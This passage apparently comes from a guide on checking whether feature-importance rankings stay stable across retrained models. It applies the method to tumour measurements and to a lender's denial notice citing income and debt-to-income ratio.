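4. If the order is still unclear, report the features as a group, with their combined score and an estimate of how often their order flips.

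Five models are enough for a quick screen but can miss moderate instability, and the tumour measurements show that even 25 may be too few. For the lender, the last step would produce a notice naming income and the debt-to-income ratio as joint reasons for a denial. Before sending it, the lender should check that the model that rejected the applicant used both.
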